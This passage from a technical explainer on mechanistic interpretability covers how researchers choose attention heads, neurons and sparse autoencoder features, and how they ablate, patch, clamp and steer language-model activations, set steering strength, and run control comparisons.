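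The table gives success rates for difference-in-means steering. Each rate is an average over 120 combinations of steering strength and number of heads, many of which nobody would choose in practice.

| Goal and model | Patching | Gradient estimate | Setting to zero | Probes | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less sycophancy, Qwen 14B | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Less sycophancy, OLMo 13B | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
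| Less sycophancy, SOLAR 10.7B | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Verse, Qwen 14B | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Verse, OLMo 13B | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Verse, SOLAR 10.7B | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

For verse, the choice of heads matters. Heads chosen by patching worked 1.6 to 3.5 times as well as heads chosen at random. Those chosen with probes worked hardly better than random ones, presumably because many heads respond to the request for verse without influencing the style of the reply.

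The advantage depends on how one steers, though, so a ranking of heads that works for one kind of change may not work for another. When Sankaranarayanan and colleagues replaced each head's output with its average on verse prompts, instead of adding a difference, the probes chose better heads than patching did in two of the three models. On Qwen, the probes reached 0.45 and patching reached 0.20.

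Sycophancy was much easier to steer. On the original prompts, changing a random 3 per cent of the heads could be enough to succeed every time. One reason may be how the experiment defines sycophancy. In one prompt, the user loves a haiku and asks for a critique; in the other, the user hates it. Steering towards the second makes the critique harsher, but a model that criticises a poem because the user seems to hate it is still deferring to the user. The heads may represent only the user's opinion, in which case steering changes that opinion inside the model but not the model's tendency to defer to it. This would fit the results on a different sycophancy dataset, where the success rate was only 10 to 30 per cent, compared with 20 to 80 per cent for verse on new writing prompts.

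On some models and tasks, steering every head at once worked as well as steering a chosen few. In those cases, ranking the heads may be unnecessary for controlling the output, but researchers still need it to support a claim that particular heads carry the trait.

### The dispute over neurons

Researchers turned to directions and SAE features partly because single neurons seemed too hard to interpret. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found that only about 1.7 per cent of a language model's neurons were interpretable, even by its most generous measure. In October and November 2026, several groups argued that researchers should reconsider neurons.

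Neurons are convenient for experiments because they are part of the trained model, so there is no second network to train and no reconstruction error. An MLP neuron also comes with its own steering vector, because it always adds its activation times one fixed output vector to the residual stream. In many current models the activation can be negative as well as positive, so a neuron can move the residual stream in either direction along that vector. Cammarata calls the two signs the neuron's poles and counts them separately.

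He estimates from preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with related offshoots. Another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. He thinks many apparently mixed neurons started with a single job and expanded from it during training. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. He warns that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one counts and what one regards as a single thing.

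His colleagues at the company Goodfire published more systematic measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many MLP blocks, or experts. When they set the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in the chosen experts to zero on every pass, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they studied. Using these descriptions, a judge model could tell passages on which a neuron fires from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. They conclude that most neurons have a single or dominant role, though some have mixed roles.

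inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. The test held the rise in loss at 2.9 per cent and measured how many neurons each model then needed per token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But larger models have far more neurons, so the number needed per token rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The low figure for Goodfire's model also depends on what one counts. The model has one expert that is active on every token, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched, and including it raises the share of neurons kept from 7.8 to about 18 per cent.

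These results are less contradictory than the papers' titles suggest, because a neuron can have one clear function while hundreds of thousands of others contribute to the same token. The large number of contributing neurons is a bigger problem for someone who wants to write out the whole computation than for an experimenter who wants to change one part of it. The sparsity test doesn't examine what the remaining neurons do, so Cammarata's 90 per cent figure has still not been independently checked.

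Two posts from Anthropic's Fellows Program look at neurons from the output side. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to the stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on text about who wrote the fourth Gospel and on text about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and adds "John" in both cases. Judged only by when it fires, it looks like a typical mixed neuron, and an automated description of when it fires doesn't mention John. The neuron adds "John" through its negative pole, so pushing it upwards would steer the model away from the name. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

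In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used these output vectors for steering. They chose neurons by both what activates them and what they add, and found that the vectors steered open models about as well as trained methods. The same kind of neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

A neuron that steers a model well may not be necessary for the model's normal behavior. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so removing the one "John" neuron would probably not stop the model from correctly naming the Gospel's author.

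Researchers can also steer with neurons without knowing what any of them do. The website *Neuron Persona Library* records how Qwen3-8B answered "Who are you?" when each of its 442,368 MLP neurons was pushed, one at a time and in both directions. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, about 4 per cent, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. With one neuron pushed, it answered that it was a smallpox virus. That reply is not enough to conclude that the neuron represents smallpox, because the first push tried was 1.25 times the typical length of the residual stream, far larger than anything a single neuron normally produces.

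So a neuron can be easy to describe, useful to manipulate, both or neither, and each claim needs its own test. Checking whether a description distinguishes passages where the neuron fires from random text tests only the description. Tigges and colleagues come closer to testing function. They switched a neuron off, had a model predict its activations from the description, and put the predicted values in its place. This reversed 73 per cent of the reversible damage. The result shows that the descriptions capture when a neuron's contribution matters. It doesn't show what the neuron would do if someone steered it on inputs where it is normally silent. Descriptions might also fail on unusual inputs. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) notes that one of the field's original aims was to anticipate problematic behaviour in unseen situations.

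There is direct evidence that how well an SAE feature can be described is only weakly related to how well it works for steering. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, trained SAEs on a very small language model, Pythia-70M. They scored 300 randomly chosen features by how well a written description predicted their activations, then steered with each one. The correlation between this score and steering success was only 0.06. Adding a penalty on large weights to the SAE's training raised the correlation to 0.14, which is still weak.

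The penalty also seemed to double the success rate, from 6.3 to 13.0 per cent. However, the 13.0 per cent figure leaves out the 115 of 300 features that had no valid description. Counting those as failures lowers the rate to 8 per cent.

### SAE features that depend on the random seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random seed, to measure how much the features depend on it. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of a counterpart in the other SAE. On Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features per SAE, only 30 per cent were shared. On the smaller Pythia 160M, 42 per cent were shared, and after nine runs about 35 per cent of the features in a typical SAE had appeared in no other. Some of these had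 good descriptions, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

Unstable features, which rarely reappear when an SAE is retrained, seem to matter less to the model's predictions. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. About 52 per cent of features reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about 10 per cent reappeared in at most 5 per cent. (They compared only decoder vectors, and their SAEs had 16,384 features each, which probably explains some of the difference from the Llama result.) Deleting unstable features hardly affected GPT-2's next-word predictions, even when they deleted four times as many to allow for their firing less often.

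Unstable features aren't simply noise, however. Suppose one SAE learns three directions *a*, *b* and *c* of length 1, all at right angles. Another might learn these instead:

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2a + 2b - c), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(2a - b + 2c), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(-a + 2b + 2c)$$

These also have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and none has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with *a*, *b* or *c*. By the 0.7 rule, the two SAEs share no features, yet both sets of directions span the same three-dimensional space. Gerasimov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2, where the unstable features from different runs span closely matching subspaces even though the individual features don't match. They reproduced the effect with synthetic data, but they don't claim that it explains every unstable feature.

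Some types of SAE are more stable than others, but the more stable ones usually have other drawbacks. The older kind, with a plain ReLU and a penalty on total activation, had almost no unstable features in the GPT-2 experiments but reconstructed the activations less accurately. With the weight penalty that Jedryszek and Crook tried, the share of surviving features that recurred across three seeds rose from under 2 to about 35 per cent, but roughly nine in ten features died during training. They suspect much of the benefit comes from having a smaller dictionary. *Aligned Training* (2026) proposes another training method that improves stability, and attributes the apparent stability of a rival design, the archetypal SAE, to runs that shared a starting point.

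Steering results for a hypothesis such as "feature 8827 in layer 22 controls whether the model writes about hair" still hold, because the decoder direction is a fixed vector, and adding it to the residual stream has the same effect whichever seed produced it. But it is doubtful that 8827 is the model's own unit for hair, since another run might have divided the same region of activation space differently. A good description of the feature doesn't settle the matter. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing, and the descriptions of many features still scored highly, though almost none of those features were stable across seeds.

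It is safer to state the hypothesis in terms of the vector itself and predict that the nearest feature in an independently trained SAE will have the same effect on the output. If no feature is a close match, the experimenter can test the subspace that the neighbouring features span. The second SAE needs to be trained with a different seed, and public collections may not include one. According to Paulo and Belrose, Google DeepMind used the same seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope, the source of the "primary" and hair features.

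## Making the change and setting its strength

Once researchers have a candidate direction for positive sentiment, they can remove it, copy its value from another review, hold it at a fixed value or add more of it. Any of these might change the model's answer, but they test different claims. For a direction *u* of length 1, most of them amount to choosing a new reading *r* and leaving everything at right angles to *u* alone:

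$$h' = h + (r - u\cdot h)\,u$$

Setting *r* to zero removes the direction. Setting it to the average reading over many inputs removes only what varies between inputs, and setting it to the reading from another run patches the direction. Adding α*u* instead raises the reading by α, whatever the reading was before.

### Ablating a part

The same options exist for a whole component, such as an attention head with output *a*:

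$$\text{zero: } a \leftarrow 0 \qquad \text{mean: } a \leftarrow \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a(x_i) \qquad \text{resample: } a \leftarrow a(x')$$

Suppose a head writes 12 along some direction on positive reviews and 8 on negative ones, for an average of 10. On a positive review, zero ablation removes all 12, including the 10 that later layers may rely on regardless of what the review says. Mean ablation replaces the 12 with 10, so it removes only the part that depends on sentiment.

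*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero is an arbitrary value to the model. Because all components share the residual stream, zeroing a head that is irrelevant to the task can disturb later components that are relevant. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) uses this to explain why its method had to keep more components to preserve performance under zero ablation. If zeroing a head breaks the behaviour, the head may have carried relevant information or may only have supplied a constant that later layers depend on.

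The result of mean ablation depends on which inputs are averaged. An average over film reviews keeps the signal that the text is a film review, while an average over web pages removes it. The mean can also be a value that the head never produces, such as 10 in this example. Resample ablation inserts a real value, 8 or 12, but it also brings in the other review's sentiment, so the experimenter must repeat the test with many donor reviews. A rarer option, optimal ablation, inserts the constant that gives the model the lowest loss. It measures how well the model could do if the part could not respond to the input.

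The choice of ablation method can change the conclusion. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) retested a published circuit for the "John and Mary" task by ablating everything outside it. The circuit preserved less of the model's behaviour under resample ablation than under mean ablation, though the difference was clear only when the researchers ablated whole components rather than connections. The circuit also scored higher when they computed the mean from more prompts. A circuit's score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the type of ablation and the reference data.

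### Copying an activation from another run

To patch an activation, the experimenter saves it at layer ℓ and position *t* in a source run and writes it over the activation at the same place in a destination run:

$$h^{\text{destination}}_{\ell,t} \leftarrow h^{\text{source}}_{\ell,t}$$

As with the two sentiment heads, copying activations from a run with the behaviour into a run without it tests whether they are sufficient for the behaviour, and copying the other way tests whether they are necessary. The second test is resample ablation with a carefully chosen donor run.

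The choice of donor makes patching more specific than ablation. In the Colosseum example from Heimersheim and Nanda, patching identifies only the parts that respond differently to the two prompts. Ablation can also disrupt a part that does the same thing for both, such as one that determines the answer should be a place, and the result would not show which kind of part mattered.

When there is no natural second prompt, experimenters can corrupt a run by adding random noise to the vectors for the input tokens. This is harder to get right than using a second prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda cite evidence that with slightly less noise than the original study used, the model can still give the correct answer, which leaves nothing to restore. Other researchers use zero ablation, which *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score chatbot replies, recommends when no contrasting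 pair is available. When there is a pair, the library by default copies activations from the worse reply into the run on the better one.

### Adding a direction and projecting it out

Steering usually adds the same multiple of *u* to every activation. To project *u* out instead, a researcher subtracts whatever reading the activation has along it:

$$h' = h - (u\cdot h)\,u$$

If *u* = (0.6, 0.8) and *h* = (5, 1), the reading is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 3.8. Projection subtracts 3.8*u* = (2.28, 3.04) from *h*, which leaves (2.72, −2.04), with a reading of 0. Adding −3.8*u* would do the same to this activation, but it would change the reading of (1, 0) from 0.6 to −3.2. Subtracting a constant vector can therefore push the model towards the opposite of a concept, while projection only sets the reading to 0.

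Researchers can also use projection to remove an unwanted concept from a steering vector before adding it. The unbalanced film reviews produced the vector (3, −4), whose second coordinate represents genre. Projecting out the genre direction, (0, 1), gives (3, 0), the same vector that the balanced reviews produced.

In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) tested this on ten concepts from AxBench. They built steering vectors from data in which about 90 per cent of the examples came from one group of topics. The average score fell from 0.565 with balanced data to 0.306, and the vectors pointed largely along the topic direction (cosine similarity 0.849). Projecting out that direction raised the score to 0.583. This requires knowing the unwanted direction, so they also developed a method that needs no topic labels. It estimates which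 directions to keep by comparing the target concept's data with data for other concepts, and it scored 0.543.

### Clamping an SAE feature

To clamp a feature from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a researcher sets its value to a constant *c* and rebuilds the activation. Jørgensen and Hansen first compute the reconstruction error *e* = *x* − *x̂*(*z*), then change one entry of *z*, decode, and add the error back. If *z*<sub>f</sub> is the feature's original value and *d*<sub>f</sub> its decoder direction, every other term cancels:

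$$x' = \hat{x}(z') + e = x + (c - z_f)\,d_f$$

For example, suppose the decoder direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the feature's value is 2. Clamping it to 5 adds 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4). On a token where the feature is off, the same clamp adds (3, 4). On a token where the feature is already at 7, it subtracts (1.2, 1.6). The amount that clamping adds therefore depends on the input. An SAE feature is off on most tokens, and there clamping it to 5 has the same effect as adding 5*d*<sub>f</sub>, but the two differ on tokens where the concept is already present.

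Adding the error back matters because the reconstruction leaves out a lot. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and these explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in its activations. If a researcher left out the error, up to 35 per cent of the variance would be lost even if they changed no feature, and they could mistake the effect of this loss for the effect of changing the feature.

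Clamping a feature to zero tests the SAE's account of the feature, which is also different from testing the direction itself by projecting it out. If *x* = (3, 1), its reading along the feature's direction (0.6, 0.8) is 2.6. The feature's value may be only 2, because other features and the error also contribute along that direction. Clamping the feature to zero then removes 2 and leaves a reading of 0.6, while projection removes the full 2.6.

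A researcher can also rescale a feature. Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, built a tool for CLIP, a model that matches images with text, in which a slider *m* changes a feature's value from *a* to

$$a' = a(1 + m), \qquad -1 \le m \le 1$$

A setting of −1 turns the feature off, and +1 doubles its value. In one case, a medical version of CLIP misclassified a melanoma because the picture had the word "regular" written over it. Switching off a feature that responds to text restored the correct class. Rescaling helps test what a feature contributes to a particular picture, but it cannot introduce a concept, because a feature at zero stays at zero.

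Templeton and colleagues state the strength of a clamp as a multiple of the feature's highest recorded value. They clamped a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to 10 times its maximum and one for errors in code to 3 times and −5 times its maximum. Their SAE encoders never output a negative value, so −5 is a large push in the opposite direction, to a value the feature never takes on its own. The multiples are also hard to compare between features, because 10 times a maximum of 2 is a push of about 20 and 10 times a maximum of 30 is about 300.

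### Editing the weights

The interventions so far change activations during a run. A researcher can also make some of the same changes permanently. A component writes to the residual stream by multiplying its internal activations by a weight matrix *W* and, in some models, adding a constant *b*. To stop it from ever writing along *u*, the researcher projects *u* out of both:

$$W' = W - u\,(u^{\top}W), \qquad b' = b - (u\cdot b)\,u$$

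This applies the projection formula to each column of *W*. If a neuron's output vector is (1, 2) and *u* is again (0.6, 0.8), its reading along *u* is 2.2, and the edited vector is (−0.32, 0.24). The neuron can still fire as strongly as before, but no longer moves the stream along *u*. If the researcher edits every matrix that writes to the stream, including the one that supplies the starting vectors for the tokens, the stream has no reading along *u* at any layer. Editing a single layer leaves the others free to write it. (In models that rescale a component's output before adding it, the edit has to allow for the rescaling.)

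Adding a fixed vector to every token is also equivalent to a weight edit, because one can add α*u* to the constant *b* instead. Clamping has no equivalent weight edit, because the amount it adds varies from token to token. A permanent edit gives less control, since it affects every prompt and every position.

| Intervention | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | What happens without the part, including its usual output? |
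| Mean ablation | Does the behaviour depend on how the part varies between inputs? |
| Patching to corrupt a clean run | Is the part necessary for the behaviour? |
| Patching to restore a corrupted run | Is the part sufficient for the behaviour? |
| Adding a direction | Does more of the direction change the output as predicted? |
| Projecting a direction out | Does the behaviour survive without any reading along the direction? |
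| Clamping an SAE feature | What does the model do if the feature has the same value on every token? |
| Editing weights | How does the model behave if its parts can never write the direction? |

### Which layer and which tokens

A change at layer 20 can only affect what happens after layer 20. If the model has already turned a review's sentiment into an answer by then, changing the sentiment is too late to affect that answer. At layer 3, the model may not yet have combined "not" and "good", and later layers may overwrite the change. Researchers therefore often start near the middle. Templeton and colleagues chose the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet because they expected it to contain abstract features. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) found that pushes at middle to late layers promoted words more closely related to the intended concept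 than pushes at early layers did.

To test a specific hypothesis, it is better to search for the layer and position to change. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest patching the whole residual stream at one layer and position at a time, then patching smaller parts wherever that has an effect. For a film review, this search might find sentiment at the word "wonderful" in early layers and at the last token of the prompt in later ones. The two prompts used for patching should line up token by token, so that each position has the same role in both.

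Because a sweep picks the best of many results, the chosen layer needs to be tested on new data. Jørgensen and Hansen developed their feature-labelling method on layer 32 of the larger Gemma 2 model, then tested it on layer 17, which they had kept out of the tuning.

Researchers also differ on which tokens to push. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a study of when language models decide to act, pushes only the final token of the prompt. Taimeskhanov and colleagues push every prompt token, and Jedryszek and Crook push only the tokens that the model generates. Jørgensen and Hansen clamp their features on all tokens, including the marker at the start of the text. (For image generators, the matching choices are regions of the picture and denoising steps.)

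Changing which tokens are pushed changes the experiment, even at the same strength. Later tokens take in information from earlier ones through attention, so a push on every token affects the answer both directly and through all the altered tokens before it. If the hypothesis is that a direction carries the model's verdict on a review, the last prompt token is a sensible place to test it. If the hypothesis is about the tone of the model's writing, the researcher should push only the generated tokens, because pushing the prompt may change how the model reads the request.

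### Measuring the strength of a push

How much a push changes an activation depends on how long the activation was to begin with. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, measured an average length of 1577 for prompt tokens at layer 20 of a small Qwen3 model. If a push of 1000 is at right angles to an activation of that length, Pythagoras's theorem gives the growth in length:

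$$\frac{\sqrt{1577^2 + 1000^2}}{1577} \approx 1.18$$

Activations on tokens that the model generates have an average length of only about 840. A push of 1000 makes an activation of that length about 1.55 times as long and turns it by 50 degrees, compared with 32 degrees for the average prompt token. The turn matters because most models rescale the stream to a standard length before each component reads it. After rescaling, the original activation keeps about 84 per cent of its size on the average prompt token, but only 64 per cent on the average generated token. The same push therefore disturbs the model's own words considerably more than it disturbs the average prompt token.

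Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that activations grew in length by an average factor of 1.57 instead of 1.18. They attribute this to the shorter activations of generated tokens, but that doesn't quite fit, because they also state that they averaged the growth over prompt tokens. A single very long activation in the prompt could produce the same figure. Suppose nineteen tokens have activations of length 800 and one has an activation of length 16,340. The average length is 1577, but the push lengthens the nineteen by a factor of 1.60 and barely changes the last, so the average growth is 1.57. Transformers often have such an outlier at the first token, and in those cases the median length is a better reference than the mean.

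The differences between models are larger still. In the same study, the average length was 772 in a Gemma 2 model and 35 in Llama 3.1 8B. A push of 10 is 29 per cent of the normal length in Llama and 0.6 per cent in Qwen, so "strength 10" is meaningless without the normal length. Xenos and colleagues avoid the problem by making the push a fraction of each token's own length:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\hat{v}$$

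Here *v̂* is the steering vector scaled to length 1. If *v̂* is perpendicular to an activation, steering with α = 0.5 lengthens that activation by a factor of √(1 + 0.5²) ≈ 1.12. This makes the disturbance comparable across layers and models, though the behaviour may still change by different amounts.

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* instead uses *r̄*, the average length of the activation vector at the token it pushes, and adds λ*r̄*/√*d* along the direction, where *d* is the number of activations in the layer. With *d* = 4,096, λ = 64 gives a push of length *r̄*, and λ = 16 gives a push a quarter as long. Every input gets the same push, which makes inputs easier to compare. Scaling by each token's own length keeps the angle similar, but it gives a very large push to any token with an unusually long activation vector.

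The size of the push also depends on the steering vector's length. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered with three features at once by adding the features' unit vectors, and the sum had a length of 1.91. A coefficient of 500 therefore gave a push of 955, where a vector of length 1 would have given 500.

Steering can change both the angle and the length of an activation, and it is safer to report both than to assume that only one matters. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026), probes trained on activations rescaled to the same length did about as well as probes trained on the originals in seven language models, and probes given only the length did little better than chance. These results give some support for changing only the angle and restoring the original length afterwards. But when the change in angle was large, strictly preserving the length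 could make the models predict text much worse.

### Choosing a strength

Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyse a simplified language model in which each token's score changes in proportion to α. If *m*<sub>z</sub> is the rate for token *z* and *p*<sub>z</sub> its current probability, then

$$\frac{dp_z}{d\alpha} = p_z\Big(m_z - \sum_y p_y m_y\Big)$$

A token becomes more likely only while its rate is above the probability-weighted average for all tokens. As α grows, steering shifts probability towards the tokens with the highest rates. This raises the average, so most tokens become more likely at first and then less likely. In this model the concept as a whole becomes steadily more likely, but prediction of ordinary text gets worse. When α is small, this damage grows with α², so halving α cuts it to about a quarter. At very large α, a real transformer's next-token probabilities depend only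 on the steering vector, not on the prompt.

Experiments on eleven models showed much the same patterns. The concept did not always become steadily more common in the generated text, because punctuation sometimes became the most likely next token and the output broke down. Some directions also switch to a different effect at higher strengths, as Hewitt's specially trained vector did.

They recommend first finding the largest strength that can be used before the output clearly breaks down, for example because a few tokens take nearly all the probability. The next step is to choose the strength below that maximum that expresses the concept most while keeping the loss of quality within a fixed limit. The best strength varies with the prompt, so any fixed value is a compromise. Sometimes no strength qualifies. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* searched for strengths that would make models more or less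 willing to act without harming their ability to tell when they should, and found none for one of its sixteen models.

A researcher can use one strength for every feature or choose one for each. Jedryszek and Crook used a strength of 5 for every feature, which is simple and prevents tuning the strength to get favourable results. But some of the features that failed in their experiment may only have needed a different strength. Anthropic tested 29 features related to social bias and political ideology in Claude 3 Sonnet, and found that the same range of strengths worked for all of them. That supports using a shared range, at least for similar features in one model, though the best value within it may still vary.

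Jørgensen and Hansen chose a strength for each feature from 20 options between 100 and 575. They generated replies to 20 instructions at every strength and divided the instructions into four groups. To get the reported score, they picked the strength that did best on three groups and scored it on the fourth, so that no strength was scored on the instructions used to choose it. They repeated this with each group held out in turn, and with ten different divisions of the instructions.

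Choosing a steering strength on the same cases used to report the score inflates that score. Suppose a method succeeds 30 per cent of the time at each of ten strengths, with independent results. Counting a test case as a success whenever any strength works gives a success rate of 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97 per cent. Choosing one strength per feature by its score on 20 test cases, and reporting that same score, gives about 46 per cent on average. A strength chosen either way succeeds on only 30 per cent of new cases. In practice, neighbouring strengths usually give similar results, so the inflation is smaller. It would also raise the score of a random direction.

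Some published results come from different data than was used to choose the strength, and others do not, even within one paper. On the FlipAct test set, *Sensitivity or Criterion?* fits both the direction and the strength on one half of the questions and reports results on the other. On the When2Call benchmark, it chooses the strength on the benchmark itself. Xenos and colleagues report each method's highest score over a range of strengths. These scores are best cases, and a user who chooses a strength in advance may not reach them. The comparison between methods is fairer, because every method gets the same advantage.

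## Control runs and side effects

Suppose a researcher adds the sentiment direction φ while a model reads negative film reviews, and the model now calls 80 per cent of them positive. The researcher first needs to know how many it called positive with no intervention, since it may have misread some of them anyway. The next comparison is a random direction of the same size. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, a test of how well AI agents find useful sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) subtract whichever of these two comparisons is higher:

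$$\text{score} = 100 \times \max\left(0,\ \frac{T_{\text{feature}} - \max(T_{\text{none}},\, T_{\text{random}})}{4}\right)$$

Each *T* is an average rating, from 0 to 4, of how strongly the replies express the target concept. If replies average 3.0 with the feature, 0.5 with no push and 1.0 with a random push, the feature scores 50. Without the random-push control, it would score 62.5.

### How much an arbitrary push can do

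A memorable reply is weak evidence on its own, because many arbitrary pushes produce one. In the single-neuron survey in Neuron Persona Library's *What Qwen3-8B says it is when one neuron is pushed*, 3.9 per cent of pushes made the model claim to be something other than an AI, even though nobody had picked the neurons for a connection to identity. At that rough base rate, 18 random pushes give a better than even chance of at least one such reply, and 40 give a 79 per cent chance. A screenshot of a model claiming to be a virus therefore means little unless its author says how many pushes they tried.

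The 3.9 per cent depends heavily on how the survey was run. Its only question, "Who are you?", encourages a claim about identity. If the first push gave an incoherent reply, the survey tried up to three weaker pushes and kept the coherent reply from the strongest one. Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled the replies, and no human has checked the labels. Numerical noise also affects some replies. Under strong pushes, about a third change when only the batch (the group of prompts processed together) changes. The personas are more stable, with 536 of 580 clear ones reappearing in reruns.

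Random directions can have sizeable effects too, even though they aren't learned in training as neurons' output vectors are. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) steered Qwen3-14B away from sycophancy and compared their vector with 320 random directions. On average, the random directions moved the score 26.5 per cent as far as the real vector did. If reversing a direction reversed its effect, the average would be about zero, because a random direction is as likely to come up as its opposite. The positive average suggests that disturbing the model raised the score somewhat, whatever the direction.

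In other experiments, random directions do almost nothing. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) used only strengths at which the text stayed coherent, and found that random directions changed ratings on a four-point scale by about 0.007. Because the effect of random directions differs between experiments, researchers can't use a figure measured in someone else's.

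"Matched size" can also mean two things. The simplest method gives both pushes the same length, but later layers may hardly respond to some directions, and then the random push loses the comparison because it barely disturbs the model. Luo and colleagues instead adjusted each push until it changed the model's predictions on neutral prompts by the same amount, measured as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

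$$\kappa = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_t p(t \mid x)\,\ln \frac{p(t \mid x)}{p_{\text{steered}}(t \mid x)}\right]$$

The target κ was about 0.1, roughly enough to turn an even choice between two tokens into a 71-to-29 choice.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) used both kinds of matching with difference-in-means vectors for seven behaviours in four chat models. Over 109 combinations of model, behaviour and strength, steering moved the model's preference between two answers towards the intended one by an average of 12.4 percentage points, while the control vectors had an average effect close to zero. This is good evidence that the effect depended on the learned vectors, at least for multiple-choice answers.

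### Unrelated concepts, shuffled labels and reversed signs

Beating random directions is a weak test in a space with thousands of dimensions, because a random direction is nearly at right angles to any given vector. The typical cosine similarity is about 1/√*d*, or 0.014 for the 5,120 activations in a layer of Qwen3-14B. A random control can rule out the explanation that any change of this size would have the same effect, but not that any change towards something the model represents would.

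To test whether a steering effect is specific to one concept, the experimenter also needs directions for other concepts. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compares vectors of equal length on simple word tasks. In a Llama model, the vector for the target task had an effect of 0.824, and no comparison direction exceeded 0.085. In a Qwen model, the target vector had an effect of 0.544, but three non-random comparison directions had effects between 0.612 and 0.665. A random direction had an effect of only 0.175, so the random control alone would have wrongly suggested that the target vector's effect was specific.

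A direction can have most of a steering vector's effect without being very close to it. In the sycophancy experiment, directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to the real vector had 73 per cent of its effect on average. This result covers only one behaviour at one layer, but it is a reason not to treat a successful vector as the model's unique direction for a concept.

Another control rebuilds the vector after randomly swapping the labels within contrast pairs, which should remove the concept and keep everything else about the data. Luo and colleagues found that much of the original direction can remain after shuffling. A quarter of their shuffled directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the real vector. If most pair differences lie roughly along one line, averaging them with random signs gives a vector along that line too, and scaling it to full strength gives nearly the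 original vector or its opposite. Four of 320 shuffled directions outperformed the real vector, enough for it to fail the strict test the researchers had set in advance, but all four had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. Researchers who use this control should report how similar the shuffled directions are to the real vector.

Reversing the direction is cheaper and often more informative. If *E*₊ is the change from pushing along a direction and *E*₋ the change from pushing against it, one can separate the part that reverses from the part that doesn't:

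$$\text{directional part} = \frac{E_+ - E_-}{2}, \qquad \text{common part} = \frac{E_+ + E_-}{2}$$

General damage from steering ends up in the common part. Raj also had a judge model rate free-text replies from 0 to 4:

| Behaviour | Pushed against | No push | Pushed towards | Directional part | Common part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 | 0.71 | −0.23 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 | 0.13 | −0.24 |
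| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 | 0 | 0.22 |

The last two columns are rough, because Raj chose the strengths for the two signs separately. Still, hallucination rose with both signs, so the vectors behaved like a disturbance in free text. On a two-choice version of TruthfulQA, the same vectors moved the answers in the intended direction in seven of eight cases.

A control run can also reverse the prompt. Luo and colleagues took 64 facts and wrote two prompts for each, one with the user asserting a wrong answer and one with the user asserting the right answer. In all four combinations of model and scoring method, steering against sycophancy made the model better at resisting the mistaken user. In three of the four, it also made the model worse at agreeing with the correct user. The vector had apparently made the model more contrary, but the steering would have looked successful in a test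 that used only mistaken users.

### The steering grid

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen point out that researchers usually check an SAE feature's label with a single run, steering with that feature alone at one typical strength. They propose a grid of runs instead, where the columns are strengths and the rows are a single feature, several features together and random directions.

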